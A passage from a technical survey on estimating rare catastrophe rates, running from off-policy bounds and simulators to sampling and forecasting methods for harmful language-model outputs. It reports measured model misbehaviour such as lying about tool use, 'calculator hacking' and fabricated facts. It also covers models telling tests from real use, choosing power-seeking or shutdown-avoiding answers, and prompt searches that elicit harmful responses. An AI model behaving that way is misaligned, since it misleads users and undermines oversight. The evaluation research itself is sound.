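| Weighted safe episodes, cut at 20 | 19% | 18% |
| Hoeffding, uncut weights | Above 100% | Above 100% |

The looser bound needs no assumption about which choices are alike, and it also holds without coverage. Thomas and colleagues prove that their lower bound remains valid in that case because missing trajectories can only reduce the estimated return. When the return is the chance of a safe episode, the method therefore treats any action the logging policy could never have taken as catastrophic. If the learned policy takes such an action in 5% of its episodes, no amount of data will bring the upper bound on the chance of catastrophe below 5%.

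Many evaluators use the *bootstrap* instead. They draw new logs at random from the recorded episodes, repeat the estimate on each, and use the spread of the results as a confidence interval. *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) argues that guaranteed bounds need too much data for fields such as robotics. In experiments by Chandak and colleagues, bootstrap intervals were much narrower than guaranteed ones but could miss the true value more often than the stated 5%. When catastrophes are rare, the log may contain none. Any log drawn from it will then contain none either, so bootstrapping the weighted catastrophe rate gives an upper bound of zero.

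### Self-normalised bounds

The self-normalised estimator avoids the enormous range that makes Hoeffding's inequality so loose. In *Confident Off-Policy Evaluation and Selection through Self-Normalized Importance Weighting*, Kuzborskij, Vernade and colleagues (2021) used this estimator to derive a lower bound on reward when each episode is a single decision. They subtract a margin for random variation from the estimate, multiply the result by a factor of at most 1 to allow for the estimator's bias, and then subtract a second margin for variation in the recorded situations.

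The evaluator calculates the first margin and the bias factor partly by simulation, repeatedly redrawing the actions from the logging policy in the recorded situations. The simulation reveals large weights that were possible but are missing from the log, which Kish's formula for the effective sample size can't do. It requires the logging policy's probabilities for every action, including those the policy didn't take.

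The bound suits ordinary rewards better than rare harms. Its proof assumes that exactly one action in each situation earns a reward, as when a classifier has to choose the right label. But when the reward is for avoiding a catastrophe, most actions usually earn it. The bound is also too loose. Even if the two policies were identical and all 10,000 recorded decisions succeeded, it would allow a failure rate of about 9%, compared with 0.03% from the rule of three.

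### Algorithms that can return no policy

A bound can be part of the learning algorithm itself. Thomas, da Silva and colleagues (2017), in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, call such algorithms *Seldonian*, after Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels. The user defines a measure g of undesirable behaviour, which is positive when a policy is unacceptable, and chooses δ. The designer must then ensure that

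P(g(returned policy) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

A typical Seldonian algorithm splits the log in two, using one part to find a promising candidate and the other to bound g. If the candidate passes this test, the algorithm returns it. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found". The test needs separate data because a candidate chosen for looking safe on some records tends to look safer on those records than it is.

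Their main medical example concerns type 1 diabetes. Before a meal, a patient injects a dose of insulin that depends on two personal settings:

dose = (blood glucose − target) / CF + meal size / CR

Too much insulin causes dangerously low blood sugar (hypoglycaemia), and severe cases can triple the five-year death rate. The algorithm considers a few adjustments to CF and CR, and treats each day as an episode. For each candidate, it uses importance sampling to calculate an approximate upper bound on hypoglycaemia, and compares this with a bound for the current settings. It returns the candidate with the best predicted reward among those that pass this comparison. With l candidates, it calculates each bound at confidence 1 − δ/(l + 1) so that all the bounds hold at once.

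The algorithm also avoids long products of weights. It draws the two settings at random once a day and keeps them for every meal, so each day's weight is a single ratio. Other evaluators can do the same if they can influence how the logging policy randomises.

Thomas and colleagues tested their Seldonian algorithm 200 times on one simulated patient. It never chose settings that increased hypoglycaemia, whereas a standard algorithm often did, even though its reward function penalised hypoglycaemia. The Seldonian algorithm could improve on the original settings with three to six months of data. By the rule of three, 200 trials with no failures put the failure rate for that patient below 1.5% with 95% confidence. Stanford News (2019) reported that the group was not yet ready to test the algorithm on real people.

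The guarantee is weaker than it may sound when harms are rare. The diabetes algorithm uses Student's t-test, which assumes the average of the weighted outcomes is roughly normally distributed, so its confidence level is only approximate. Thomas and colleagues suggest scoring undesirable outcomes as −1 and everything else as 0. If the user scores catastrophes this way and the log contains none, all the scores are zero, and so are the bounds for the current policy and every candidate. In the published pseudocode, every candidate with at least one usable record then passes.

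They also describe a version that scores safe outcomes as 1 and requires the chance of an undesirable outcome to stay below a fixed limit that the user sets. It uses the weights of safe episodes, so a log without catastrophes no longer gives a bound of zero. The fixed limit also means that a new policy isn't judged safe just because it is no more dangerous than the current one.

### Conditional value at risk

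A bound on the probability of a crash doesn't account for severity, which can range from a broken bumper to several deaths. In the running example, suppose nine out of ten crashes have a loss of 10 and the tenth has a loss of 100. *Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) is the average outcome over a chosen fraction of the worst episodes, such as the worst 1% of all episodes.

| | Logging policy | Learned policy |
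|---|---|---|
| Average cost, all episodes | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Average cost, worst 1% | 9.5 | 27.8 |
| Average cost, worst 0.1% | 54.9 | 100 |

Another common measure, *value at risk*, gives only the cost at the edge of the worst 1%. For the learned policy this is 10, and it would still be 10 if the severe crashes cost 1,000 each, whereas the CVaR would rise from 27.8 to about 206. CVaR is useful because it reflects how bad the severe crashes are, but this also makes it hard to estimate. The log contains only about five severe crashes, and a single one with a large weight could dominate the result.

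### Off-policy risk assessment

An evaluator may want the average return, its variance and the CVaR of the same policy. *Off-policy risk assessment* estimates the whole distribution of returns first and then calculates every measure from it. Let Gᵢ be the return of episode i, with lower returns being worse. The estimated probability of a return of t or less is

F̂(t) = (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢ · 1{Gᵢ ≤ t}

where the last factor is 1 if Gᵢ is at most t and 0 otherwise. This is ordinary importance sampling, repeated for every value of t.

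Chandak, Niekum and colleagues (2021), in *Universal Off-Policy Evaluation*, put a confidence band around this curve. They choose several values of t, calculate an interval for F at each, and divide δ among the intervals so that all of them hold together. Since F never falls as t rises, the intervals also limit its values between the chosen points. To bound the CVaR, the evaluator finds the curve inside the band with the worst possible tail. The same band also bounds the mean, the variance and any other measure, and all these bounds hold at once with probability 1 − δ.

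*Off-Policy Risk Assessment in Contextual Bandits* (Huang, Leqi and colleagues, 2021) considers single decisions and shows that, for many risk measures, the error in the estimated risk is at most a constant L times the largest error in the estimated cumulative distribution of returns. If returns lie between 0 and D, L is D for the mean and D/q for the average over the worst fraction q, so the error bound for the worst 1% is 100 times the bound for the mean.

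*Off-Policy Risk Assessment in Markov Decision Processes* (Huang, Leqi and colleagues, 2022) extends the method to sequences of decisions. With a large enough log, the curve's largest error is roughly √(E_b[w²]/n), up to a constant. The paper also proves that no estimator can improve on this by more than a constant factor in the worst case. In the running example, the average squared weight is 46.5, so the error is about 7 percentage points. Multiplying this by 100 to bound the error in the worst-1% average gives almost seven times the entire range of possible returns. Ignoring the constants, reducing that bound to a tenth of the range would take about 46 million episodes.

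The importance sampling version is therefore impractical for long episodes. Huang and colleagues also developed a doubly robust version, which uses a learned model to predict the whole distribution of returns instead of only the average. In their experiments on several simulated environments, this version had much lower error and variance than importance sampling alone. When the model is accurate, the variance reaches the theoretical minimum for an unbiased estimator, but that minimum can still be large. In the running example, even a perfect value model barely reduced the noise.

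Chandak and colleagues tested their bounds on a diabetes simulator, a recommendation system and a grid task. The estimates came close to the true distributions, and the bounds on the mean were competitive with those from a method designed only to bound the mean. Bounds on the CVaR and the variance needed more data to become tight than bounds on the median. Bootstrap bounds were again much narrower but had no guarantee.

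They also suggest a way to allow for a change of setting, such as a move to another hospital. If the new setting changes the probability of any range of low returns by at most ε, the evaluator can widen the band by ε on each side. For rare catastrophes, this allowance can quickly become the largest part of the bound. If the catastrophe probability is 2%, allowing for a shift of one percentage point raises it to 3%, and the evaluator can't tell from the original log whether one point is enough.

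### Extending the tail with extreme value theory

If the log contains too few extreme losses, an evaluator can try to predict them from less extreme ones. *Extreme value theory* provides a formula for this. The evaluator chooses a high threshold u and looks only at losses X above it. For a wide class of distributions, the excess over a sufficiently high threshold approximately follows a *generalised Pareto distribution*:

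P(X − u > y | X > u) ≈ (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

The scale σ sets the typical size of the excess, and the shape ξ determines how quickly larger losses become rarer. A higher ξ means a heavier tail. The evaluator fits both to the recorded losses above u and then extends the curve to losses larger than any in the log. If s is the share of episodes above u divided by the smaller fraction of interest, the average loss over that fraction is

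CVaR ≈ u + σ/(1 − ξ) · [1 + (s^ξ − 1)/ξ]

For example, suppose 5% of 10,000 logged episodes have losses above u, and the evaluator wants the average over the worst 0.1%. Only about ten episodes are that bad, but 500 are available to fit the curve, and s is 50. With σ = 10, the answer depends strongly on ξ:

| Shape ξ | Average loss over the worst 0.1% |
|---|---|
| 0 | u + 49 |
| 0.2 | u + 87 |
| 0.4 | u + 174 |

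The choice of u involves a compromise. A lower threshold provides more records, but the formula may not yet fit them well.

*Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* (Pérez Mendoza and Godin, 2026) uses this method to train neural networks in a simulated market where prices occasionally jumped sharply upward. The networks hedged an option by trading the underlying asset to offset losses on the option. One group learned to minimise the average of the worst 0.1% of recorded losses, and the other learned to minimise the average estimated from the fitted curve.

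On 100,000 ordinary market paths, the two approaches had the same average loss and similar largest losses, 50.1 and 48.8. Pérez Mendoza and Godin then tested them on 3,000 paths from the most extreme 0.1% of the market's outcomes. On those paths, the network trained with the fitted curve had an average loss of 10.0, compared with 17.5 for the other, and its largest loss was 84, compared with 114.

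These results suggest that modelling the tail can help train a policy for extreme events, but they are little evidence that the fitted curve estimates risk accurately. In a separate comparison over four training runs, the two approaches ended with similar average losses over the worst 0.1%, the quantity both were meant to minimise. Pérez Mendoza and Godin warn that the result on extreme paths doesn't imply an equal reduction in overall risk. They also simulated as many paths as they wanted under the policy they were training, so they needed no importance weights. With weights as uneven as those in the running example, 500 recorded losses above u would provide only about as much information as 11 equally weighted ones.

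Their proof that the estimate converges to the true CVaR assumes that losses above u follow the generalised Pareto distribution exactly. They point out that passing a goodness-of-fit test doesn't establish this. The assumption is most doubtful when moderate and extreme losses have different causes. For example, a log with many instances of hard braking may support a good prediction of harder braking, but it contains no information about how often the brakes fail completely. The method also needs a graded measure of harm, such as collision speed, so it can't estimate the tail from labels that record only whether a crash happened.

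### Setting a threshold and withholding approval

The evaluator should choose the acceptable level of risk before seeing the result, considering how often people will use the policy. If the policy runs 100,000 episodes a year, a catastrophe probability of 0.12% allows 120 catastrophes a year. Limiting the expected number to one a year would require a probability of at most 0.001%. By the rule of three, showing this directly would take about 300,000 episodes of the policy itself without a catastrophe.

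A threshold can also apply to individual actions. In *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026) build a model of the environment from the log, with an interval around each transition probability, and remove actions whose worst-case chance of reaching an unsafe state exceeds a threshold. They use Hoeffding's inequality for simplicity and note that tighter intervals may be possible. The difference is large for rare catastrophes. With 5,000 recorded risky choices and no catastrophes, their interval would allow a catastrophe probability of about 2.2% per choice, compared with 0.06% from the binomial bound. Their threshold also ignores risks taken earlier in the episode, so the total risk can be unacceptable even if each action is below the threshold.

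Testing several policies on the same log makes a false approval more likely. In *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh let the user choose a minimum performance and an allowed error probability δ for each test. They originally stated that the chance of accepting a policy below the minimum over k rounds of testing was at most 2δ. Thomas (2017) corrected this bound to kδ in *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015*. With 20 tests at δ = 5%, the corrected bound is 100%, which guarantees nothing. Dividing δ by the number of tests brings the overall bound back to 5%, often with only a modest loosening of each test's bound. For example, if a log of n episodes contains no catastrophes, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 3/n on the probability of catastrophe, and adjusting for 20 policies raises it to about 6/n.

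An evaluator should withhold approval when the upper bound exceeds the threshold, even if the estimate is low. Approval is also unjustified when the bound is low but one of its assumptions is in doubt. The confidence level accounts only for sampling error, not for mislabelled catastrophes, unrecorded factors that influenced the decisions, or differences in risk among actions the evaluator has grouped together.

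With a threshold of 3%, for instance, an evaluator in the running example would approve the learned policy using the binomial bound of 2.5%, but not using the bound of 19% from weighted episodes. Approval would be correct, because the true probability of catastrophe is 1.98%. In the earlier variant where later risky choices are more dangerous than the first, the binomial bound would still be 2.5%, so the evaluator would wrongly approve a policy whose true probability of catastrophe is 3.7%. Counting the two kinds of choice separately would raise the bound to about 5%, and the evaluator would refuse.

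## Finding catastrophes the log does not contain

A log without catastrophes puts an upper bound on the learned policy's probability of catastrophe, but the bound may be too high to be useful. In the running example, 5,000 risky choices that all turned out harmless would still be consistent with a catastrophe probability of 0.12%. An evaluator who needs a tighter bound must use evidence from outside the log, and every way of doing so adds an assumption that the evaluator can't check against the log.

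### Turning up the danger in a simulator

A simulator lets the evaluator run the learned policy without hurting anyone. Counting rare failures takes many runs, so the evaluator can make the dangerous event more common in the simulator and then give those runs less weight to correct for this, as Owen did with the software project.

Frank, Mannor and Precup (2008), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events*, applied the idea to events that happen regardless of what the policy does, such as a gust of wind that rolls a robot over. If the event's true probability is ε and the simulator uses ε̂ instead, the weight for each step is

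ε / ε̂ if the event happens, and (1 − ε) / (1 − ε̂) if it doesn't.

The evaluator has to know ε, but doesn't need to know how the environment behaves with or without the event.

The same weights work in the running example, where the danger comes with the risky choice. Suppose the evaluator simulates 1,000 episodes of the learned policy and raises the chance of catastrophe for each risky choice above its true value of 1%.

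| Danger of a risky choice in the simulator | Simulated episodes ending in catastrophe | Standard error of the weighted estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (true value) | 2% | 0.44 points |
| 10% | 18% | 0.13 points |
| 40% | 57% | 0.07 points |
| 90% | 86% | 1.8 points |

The weighted estimate averages 1.98% in every row. At 40%, about 570 of the 1,000 episodes end in catastrophe instead of about 20, and each catastrophe contributes much less to the estimate. These 1,000 episodes are as informative as about 38,000 ordinary ones. At 90%, safe outcomes are rare, so each risky choice that ends safely multiplies the episode's weight by 9.9. A catastrophe that follows several such choices has an enormous weight, as can happen in a long log.

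Frank and colleagues derived a rule for choosing the rate when all rewards are positive, which sets an event's sampling probability equal to its share of the state's expected value. When that value is the risk of catastrophe, a risky choice with ten decisions left carries a total risk of 2.77%, of which 1 percentage point is immediate, so the rule gives a rate of about 36%. At the last decision, all the risk is immediate, and the rule gives 100%. Their algorithm estimates these shares during the simulation and keeps the rate slightly away from 0 and 1.

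The method fails if the simulator is wrong. Suppose the evaluator believes that a risky choice has a 0.1% chance of catastrophe when the true chance is 1%. Raising the simulated chance to 40% produces hundreds of catastrophes, but the weights scale them down to match the mistaken 0.1%. The estimate is 0.20%, with a standard error of only 0.007 percentage points, while the true probability is ten times as high. Running more simulations would reduce the standard error without correcting the estimate.

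Raising the rate saves computing time, but it provides no evidence about the true rate. That evidence has to come from another source, such as laboratory tests of how often a part fails. Raising the rate also can't reveal a danger that the simulator leaves out. If the simulated car's brakes never fail, the estimate excludes brake failure however the rates are set.

### Learning which disturbances cause failure

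Most environments have many sources of chance, but few of them affect whether a policy fails. *Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2021) treats the environment as an adversary that learns which disturbances lead to failure, such as movements of surrounding cars or sensor noise. The policy under evaluation stays fixed, and each disturbance is weighted by its real probability divided by the probability the adversary gave it.

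The method was tested in a small grid world where the policy failed about 4 times in 1,000, sometimes by entering moving lava. Its estimate settled after an average of 552 episodes, compared with 19,306 for ordinary simulation. Its episodes were longer, so the number of simulated steps fell by a smaller factor, from 78,300 to 8,884. Both methods gave nearly correct estimates, and the new method's varied about half as much between runs.

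An opponent that learns from its successes may keep repeating the first kind of failure it finds. Other kinds then rarely appear, and have very large weights when they do. Corso, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation*, therefore train several opponents and weight each run by its probability under the ordinary simulator divided by its probability under the whole mixture. If the mixture includes the ordinary simulator as an equal member, no weight can exceed the number of members. This prevents a badly trained opponent from ruining the estimate, although a failure that no opponent has found remains as rare as before. On a simulated pendulum that a controller had to keep upright, their estimates were more accurate than those from ordinary simulation and used fewer samples.

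Multiplying importance ratios is also a problem in long simulations. In *When Machine Learning Meets Importance Sampling*, Zhao and Chen (2025) replaced the product of ratios with a learned ratio for each state, as the state-distribution methods do for logs. They estimated how often too many jobs build up in a network of two servers, one feeding the other. Their errors were smaller than with the standard method, which weights whole paths. They knew the transition probabilities of both the real network and the altered one.

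These methods all need the real probability of each disturbance. An engineer may have measured a sensor's noise, but the chance that a pedestrian steps into the road at a given moment is usually an expert's guess, and any error in that guess carries over into the final estimate.

### Rare responses from language models

The probabilities are available when the model under evaluation is the only source of chance. A language model assigns a probability to every token it might write, so it is an exact simulator of its own single response to a fixed prompt.

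In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five models. When each model always chose its most likely next token, it answered between 0.3% and 16.6% of the requests harmfully. When each model instead gave 10,000 randomly sampled responses to each request, between 18% and 99.5% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

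Generating 10,000 responses per request takes a lot of compute, so the study sampled from an altered version of each model that gave harmful answers more often, then reweighted the responses. The results matched those from direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer responses. About 500 were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000.

The method requires access to the model's parameters. It also requires a reliable automatic judge, because false alarms can outnumber real harms when harms are rare. The estimate applies only to the exact wording of the request. When Angell and colleagues had another model reword the requests without trying to defeat the safeguards, the probability of a harmful answer sometimes changed by several orders of magnitude.

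Yang and colleagues' method also samples from an altered model. For particular tokens that appear with probabilities between one in 10 million and one in a billion, it was on average over 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, even counting the training of the altered model. With 128 samples per estimate, the 95th-percentile error was still a factor of about 16 on average. The main risk is that the altered model learns one way of producing the event and misses others, which makes the weights unstable. Checking the estimates took so much sampling that the tests used only fairly small models.

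Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, estimate rare events without building an altered model. They have the model write many responses at once, pause it partway, and group the unfinished responses by how likely they look to end badly. They then copy responses in the sparse groups and drop some from the crowded ones.

For example, suppose 2 of 100 unfinished responses look dangerous, and each of the 100 has a weight of 0.01. The method might continue 50 copies drawn from the dangerous two, each weighted 0.0004, and 50 drawn from the others, each weighted 0.0196. Each group keeps its total weight, so a poor grouping makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. The original model writes every token, so an evaluator can reuse the responses if the definition of harm changes. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models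 with Proper Evaluation* (2026) applies a related splitting method to a model's internal activations. Another problem, raised in its title, is how to score estimates of such small probabilities.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

An exact probability for one prompt doesn't measure how often users will send prompts like it, but we can estimate that from recent logs. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al.) describes how OpenAI uses its logs to forecast the behaviour of an unreleased model. OpenAI samples past conversations at random, cuts each one off after a user's message, and has the new model write the next reply. Automated graders check the replies for 20 kinds of bad behaviour, including disallowed content and lying about the use of tools. The forecast for each behaviour is the share of replies that show it. A separate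 audit looks for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.

This approach needs no importance weights because the new model writes the replies itself. Each reply counts once, however unlikely the old model was to write it. The log has to cover the situations the new model will face, but not the replies it will give.

In the running example, the equivalent would be to put the learned policy at each logged decision and let it choose. It would choose the risky action 20% of the time, but the evaluator would still need a way to find out which choices would lead to catastrophe. In a chat, by contrast, the harm is often in the reply itself, so a grader can find it.

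Replay also makes it harder for a model to recognise that it is being tested. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, it labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests. For standard evaluation sets, the figure was 99% to 100%.

### How accurate the forecasts were

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, including about 700,000 with GPT-5.4 that were used to check the forecasts for that model. Williams and colleagues filed their first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. They then improved the simulation and filed new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes.

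Here are some of them, in cases per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | Forecast | Observed | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 15.9 | 1.0× |
| Lying about tools | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.0× |
| Hateful content | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6× |
| Fabricated facts | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5× |
| Extremist content | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.5× |
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21× |

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5-fold across all its forecasts, and the median for GPT-5.4 alone is about the same. It also warns of tail errors roughly ten times larger. For GPT-5.4, five of the 20 forecasts were wrong by more than a factor of two, and all five were too low, which is worse for safety than being too high.

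The forecasts were not clearly better than assuming each behaviour would stay as common as it was under the previous model. They were closer for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but their average score on the measure chosen in advance was slightly worse. They did better on behaviours whose rates changed by at least half, where they were closer for eight of 11. But an evaluator can't select those behaviours beforehand, because the size of the change is only known after release.

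To find the source of the errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. The openings were therefore the right ones, so any difference from the model's real behaviour had to come from the simulation. These differences accounted for most of the largest errors. Without them, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5. Some of the differences arose because the simulation ran the model through different software from the live service, a problem they have since fixed.

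According to OpenAI, the method can measure rates as low as about 1 in 200,000 messages. If a behaviour occurs at that rate, a sample of 200,000 replies still has a 37% chance of containing no cases. Noticing an unlisted kind of misbehaviour takes more examples. In their audit of real GPT-5.4 conversations, Williams and colleagues assumed they would notice any new kind that appeared at least ten times in the sample of 700,000. A behaviour has to occur about once in 35,000 conversations to be nearly certain of appearing that often.

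A catastrophe that happens once in 10 million conversations would be missing from about nine in ten simulations of a million conversations each. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more of the dangerous conversations and using weights to correct for the oversampling, but they have not yet tried it.

### When the model's actions change what follows

Each replay starts from a situation the old model helped create and stops after one reply, so it misses any danger that the new model builds up over several steps.

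In the variant of the running example where later risky choices are more dangerous than the first, replaying logged decisions one at a time underestimates the learned policy's danger by about half, even if the evaluator can see whether each choice causes a catastrophe. Only about 20% of the logged decisions follow an earlier risky choice, compared with about 55% when the learned policy runs the whole episode. The replay therefore gives a catastrophe probability of 0.20% per decision, when the true figure is 0.38%. Over ten decisions, it gives 2.0% instead of 3.7%, the same error as the plug-in estimate that ignored the difference between first and later risky choices.

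The effect seems to be smaller in chats. Williams and colleagues found that replacing the old model's conversations with the new model's own changed the forecasts much less than faults in the simulation did. Early experiments with several replies in a row also brought no meaningful improvement. But these tests compared successive versions of a chat model on faults visible in a single reply, so their results may not apply to an agent that acts for hours.

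Agents also need a substitute for live systems to act on. For coding agents, OpenAI uses another language model to simulate the results of commands, much like the learned world models described earlier. OpenAI tested this on about 120,000 records of its own employees' work. A judge model compared real and simulated continuations, and at first it picked the simulated one as real 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, after the simulator was given access to the original records, the code as it stood at the time, past command results and read-only network services. But a simulated result can look realistic and still be wrong about whether a particular command would have destroyed a database.

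### Forecasting from the most dangerous prompts

Even a large set of test prompts is tiny compared with the number that a widely used model receives. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict the worst of many thousands of prompts from a test set of a few hundred. They measure each prompt's *elicitation probability* p, the chance that a response to it shows the behaviour in question. This carries information even if no test response has shown the behaviour, because a prompt with a 1% chance is more worrying than one with a 0.001% chance. They then convert p into a score,

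ψ = −ln(−ln p)

and fit a straight line to the ten highest scores, plotted against the logarithm of how rare such a score is among the test prompts. Extreme value theory, which the earlier CVaR estimates also used, predicts a straight line for a broad class of distributions. Extending the line gives a forecast for larger numbers of prompts.

For example, suppose the most dangerous 1 in 100 prompts have an elicitation probability of at least 0.001%, and the most dangerous 1 in 1,000 have at least 0.01%. Then −ln p has fallen from 11.5 to 9.2, a factor of 0.8. If it keeps falling by that factor with every tenfold increase in the number of prompts, the forecasts are:

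| Number of prompts | Highest elicitation probability expected |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.001% |
| 1,000 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 0.06% |
| 100,000 | 0.28% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9% |

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 test prompts to forecast the highest probability, among 10,000 to 90,000 new prompts, of eliciting a harmful output, usually one specific sentence. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. About 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten, so some of the others must have been very far off. Fitting a bell curve to all the scores instead gave an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. The bell curve's forecasts were too low 72% of the time, compared with about a third of the time for the method.

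They also forecast the chance that at least one response in a whole deployment would contain the sentence. With 1,000 test prompts, the forecasts were off by an average of 1.3 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 20.

In another test, a model received varying instructions and answered multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. Forecasts of its highest probability of choosing the misaligned answer were off by 5 percentage points on average. The average error was 14 points in the cases where a developer would most need a forecast, which are those where no test prompt had made the misaligned answer the more likely one.

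The method assumes that later prompts come from the same source as the test prompts. Attackers who learn from failed attempts break this assumption. The method also assumes that the ten highest scores already follow the pattern of the extreme tail. If one prompt in a million contained a phrase that abruptly changed the model's behaviour, a test set of 1,000 would probably contain no sign of it. Jones and colleagues checked forecasts for at most a thousand times as many prompts as they tested, but popular models receive billions of prompts.

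Angell and colleagues combined this kind of forecast with their own estimates of elicitation probabilities and found that it predicted the worst risk among unseen prompts well. However, they wrote 25 rewordings of each of 309 requests and split all the rewordings at random, 30% for fitting and 70% for checking. For almost every unseen prompt, the fitting set therefore contained other rewordings of the same request, which makes the forecast much easier than it would be for new requests.

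### Searching for the tail from outside

An outside evaluator usually can't see a commercial model's parameters or its users' conversations. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of extreme behaviour using only prompts and responses. The paper tests two behaviours, endless repetition and extremely long answers, which waste computing power but are far from catastrophic.

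The RareTrap method divides one rare event into a series of more common ones. It draws random points and converts each into a string of 40 tokens, using the numerical representations of tokens in a small separate model. It sends 1,000 of these prompts to the model under test and keeps the 10% with the longest answers. It then makes small random changes to the kept prompts, accepting only changes whose answers stay above the length cutoff for that 10%, until it again has 1,000 prompts. It repeats the selection and the changes until enough answers pass the target length.

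On Claude Sonnet 4.6, set to a high level of reasoning, the minimum length rose from 878 tokens to 1,719 and then 8,118. Of the prompts at that last level, 33.5% reached the target of 20,000. The estimated probability is therefore

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335 = 0.0335%

This took 3,700 prompts, while the same number of purely random prompts would have produced only about one such answer. The estimate for GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting was 1.3%.

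Eshra and colleagues compared RareTrap with direct sampling in four cases, running it five times in each. In all four, the average of the five estimates fell within direct sampling's 95% interval. They do not claim that RareTrap is accurate for probabilities much smaller than those they could check. In their main tests, the models always chose the most likely next token, so each prompt had one fixed answer. The two commercial models answered with some randomness, so a prompt could pass a threshold partly by luck.

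The result also depends heavily on which prompts count as typical. Using a different small model to generate them changed some estimates by up to a factor of 100. Few people would type the generated prompts, and Claude's safety filter blocked 73% of the initial ones. Eshra and colleagues say that their figures can be used to compare models under the same conditions, but not to estimate how often the behaviour happens in real use.

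The search also needs a measure of severity that rises gradually. Answer length is one such measure, because an answer of 8,000 tokens is a step towards one of 20,000. A simulator could similarly score a car by how narrowly it avoids a collision. If the only record is whether an agent deleted a database, every harmless run has the same score, so the scores can't guide the search towards a deletion until one happens by chance.

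## Testing the evaluation method itself

An evaluator can check an estimated catastrophe rate against a direct count only when catastrophes are common enough to count. For rarer catastrophes, the evaluator has to test the method on problems where the true rate is known, then judge how closely the real problem resembles them.

### Ranking, rates and bounds

Researchers can test whether a method ranks the safer of two policies first, whether its estimated catastrophe rates are close to the true ones, or whether its 95% upper bounds hold for at least 95% of logs. Passing one test is little evidence that a method will pass the others. A method that estimates every policy's catastrophe probability at a tenth of its true value still ranks the policies perfectly. An upper bound that is always 100% always holds, so a test of bounds has to record how high they are as well as how often they fail.

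Testing a bound takes many logs, because a single log shows only whether the bound held that time. Haroon and Fleming redrew the labels behind their safety certificates 2,000 times for each combination of task, training run and sample size, so the sampling error in the rate of wrong certificates was at most about 0.6 percentage points. To calculate an upper limit on the share of issued certificates that are wrong, they divide the promised error rate of 10% by the probability of issuing a certificate. The limit is 20% if the method issues a certificate half the time, but it rises to 200%, which guarantees nothing, if the method issues one only 5% of the time.

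Many analysts calculate a 95% upper bound by adding 1.645 standard errors to the estimate. The same kind of test shows that, with importance weighting in the running example, this bound would fall below the true value of 1.98% in about a fifth of logs instead of the intended twentieth. Most of these failures come from logs with no heavily weighted catastrophes.

### Scoring estimates of small probabilities

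Most studies score estimates by squared error, which is a poor measure for rare harms. If the true probability of a harm is one in a million, an estimate of zero has a squared error of (10⁻⁶)², and an estimate of ten times the true value has a squared error of (9 × 10⁻⁶)². The squared error is therefore 81 times smaller for the estimate of zero, even though that estimate implies the harm can't happen.

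This can reverse a comparison between methods. In the running example with 20 decisions per episode, the true catastrophe probability is 3.9% and importance weighting has a standard error of 6.0 points. A method that always estimated zero would rank higher, because its error would be only 3.9 points.

The *Itakura–Saito loss* depends on the ratio of the true probability q to the estimate p:

loss = q/p − ln(q/p) − 1

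A tenfold underestimate gives a loss of 10 − 2.3 − 1 = 6.7, and a tenfold overestimate gives a loss of 0.1 + 2.3 − 1 = 1.4. These losses are the same whether the event's probability is one in a thousand or one in a billion. But an estimate of zero gives an infinite loss, so one such estimate makes a method's average loss infinite.

Another option is to square the difference between the logarithms of p and q. This treats tenfold errors in either direction alike, but it is also infinite at zero, and it favours the wrong answer when the probability is uncertain. Suppose the probability is equally likely to be one in a million or one in 10,000. The average, about 50 in a million, is the right figure for predicting how many harms to expect, but an answer of 10 in a million minimises the expected squared logarithmic error. Statisticians call a loss *proper* if the average minimises its expected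 value, as it does for squared error and the Itakura–Saito loss.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, published in July 2026, proposes a proper loss that stays finite at zero:

loss = q^(α−2−γ) · ∫ (t − q)(t + ε)^(−α) dt, with t running from q to p

The parameter α sets how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate. Raising γ gives rarer events more weight in the average, so that with γ = 1 an event ten times rarer counts ten times as much. The small constant ε keeps the loss finite when p is zero. With γ and ε both at zero, tenfold errors cost the following:

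| α | Tenfold underestimate | Tenfold overestimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (half the squared error, relative to q²) | 0.4 | 40.5 |
| 1.5 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
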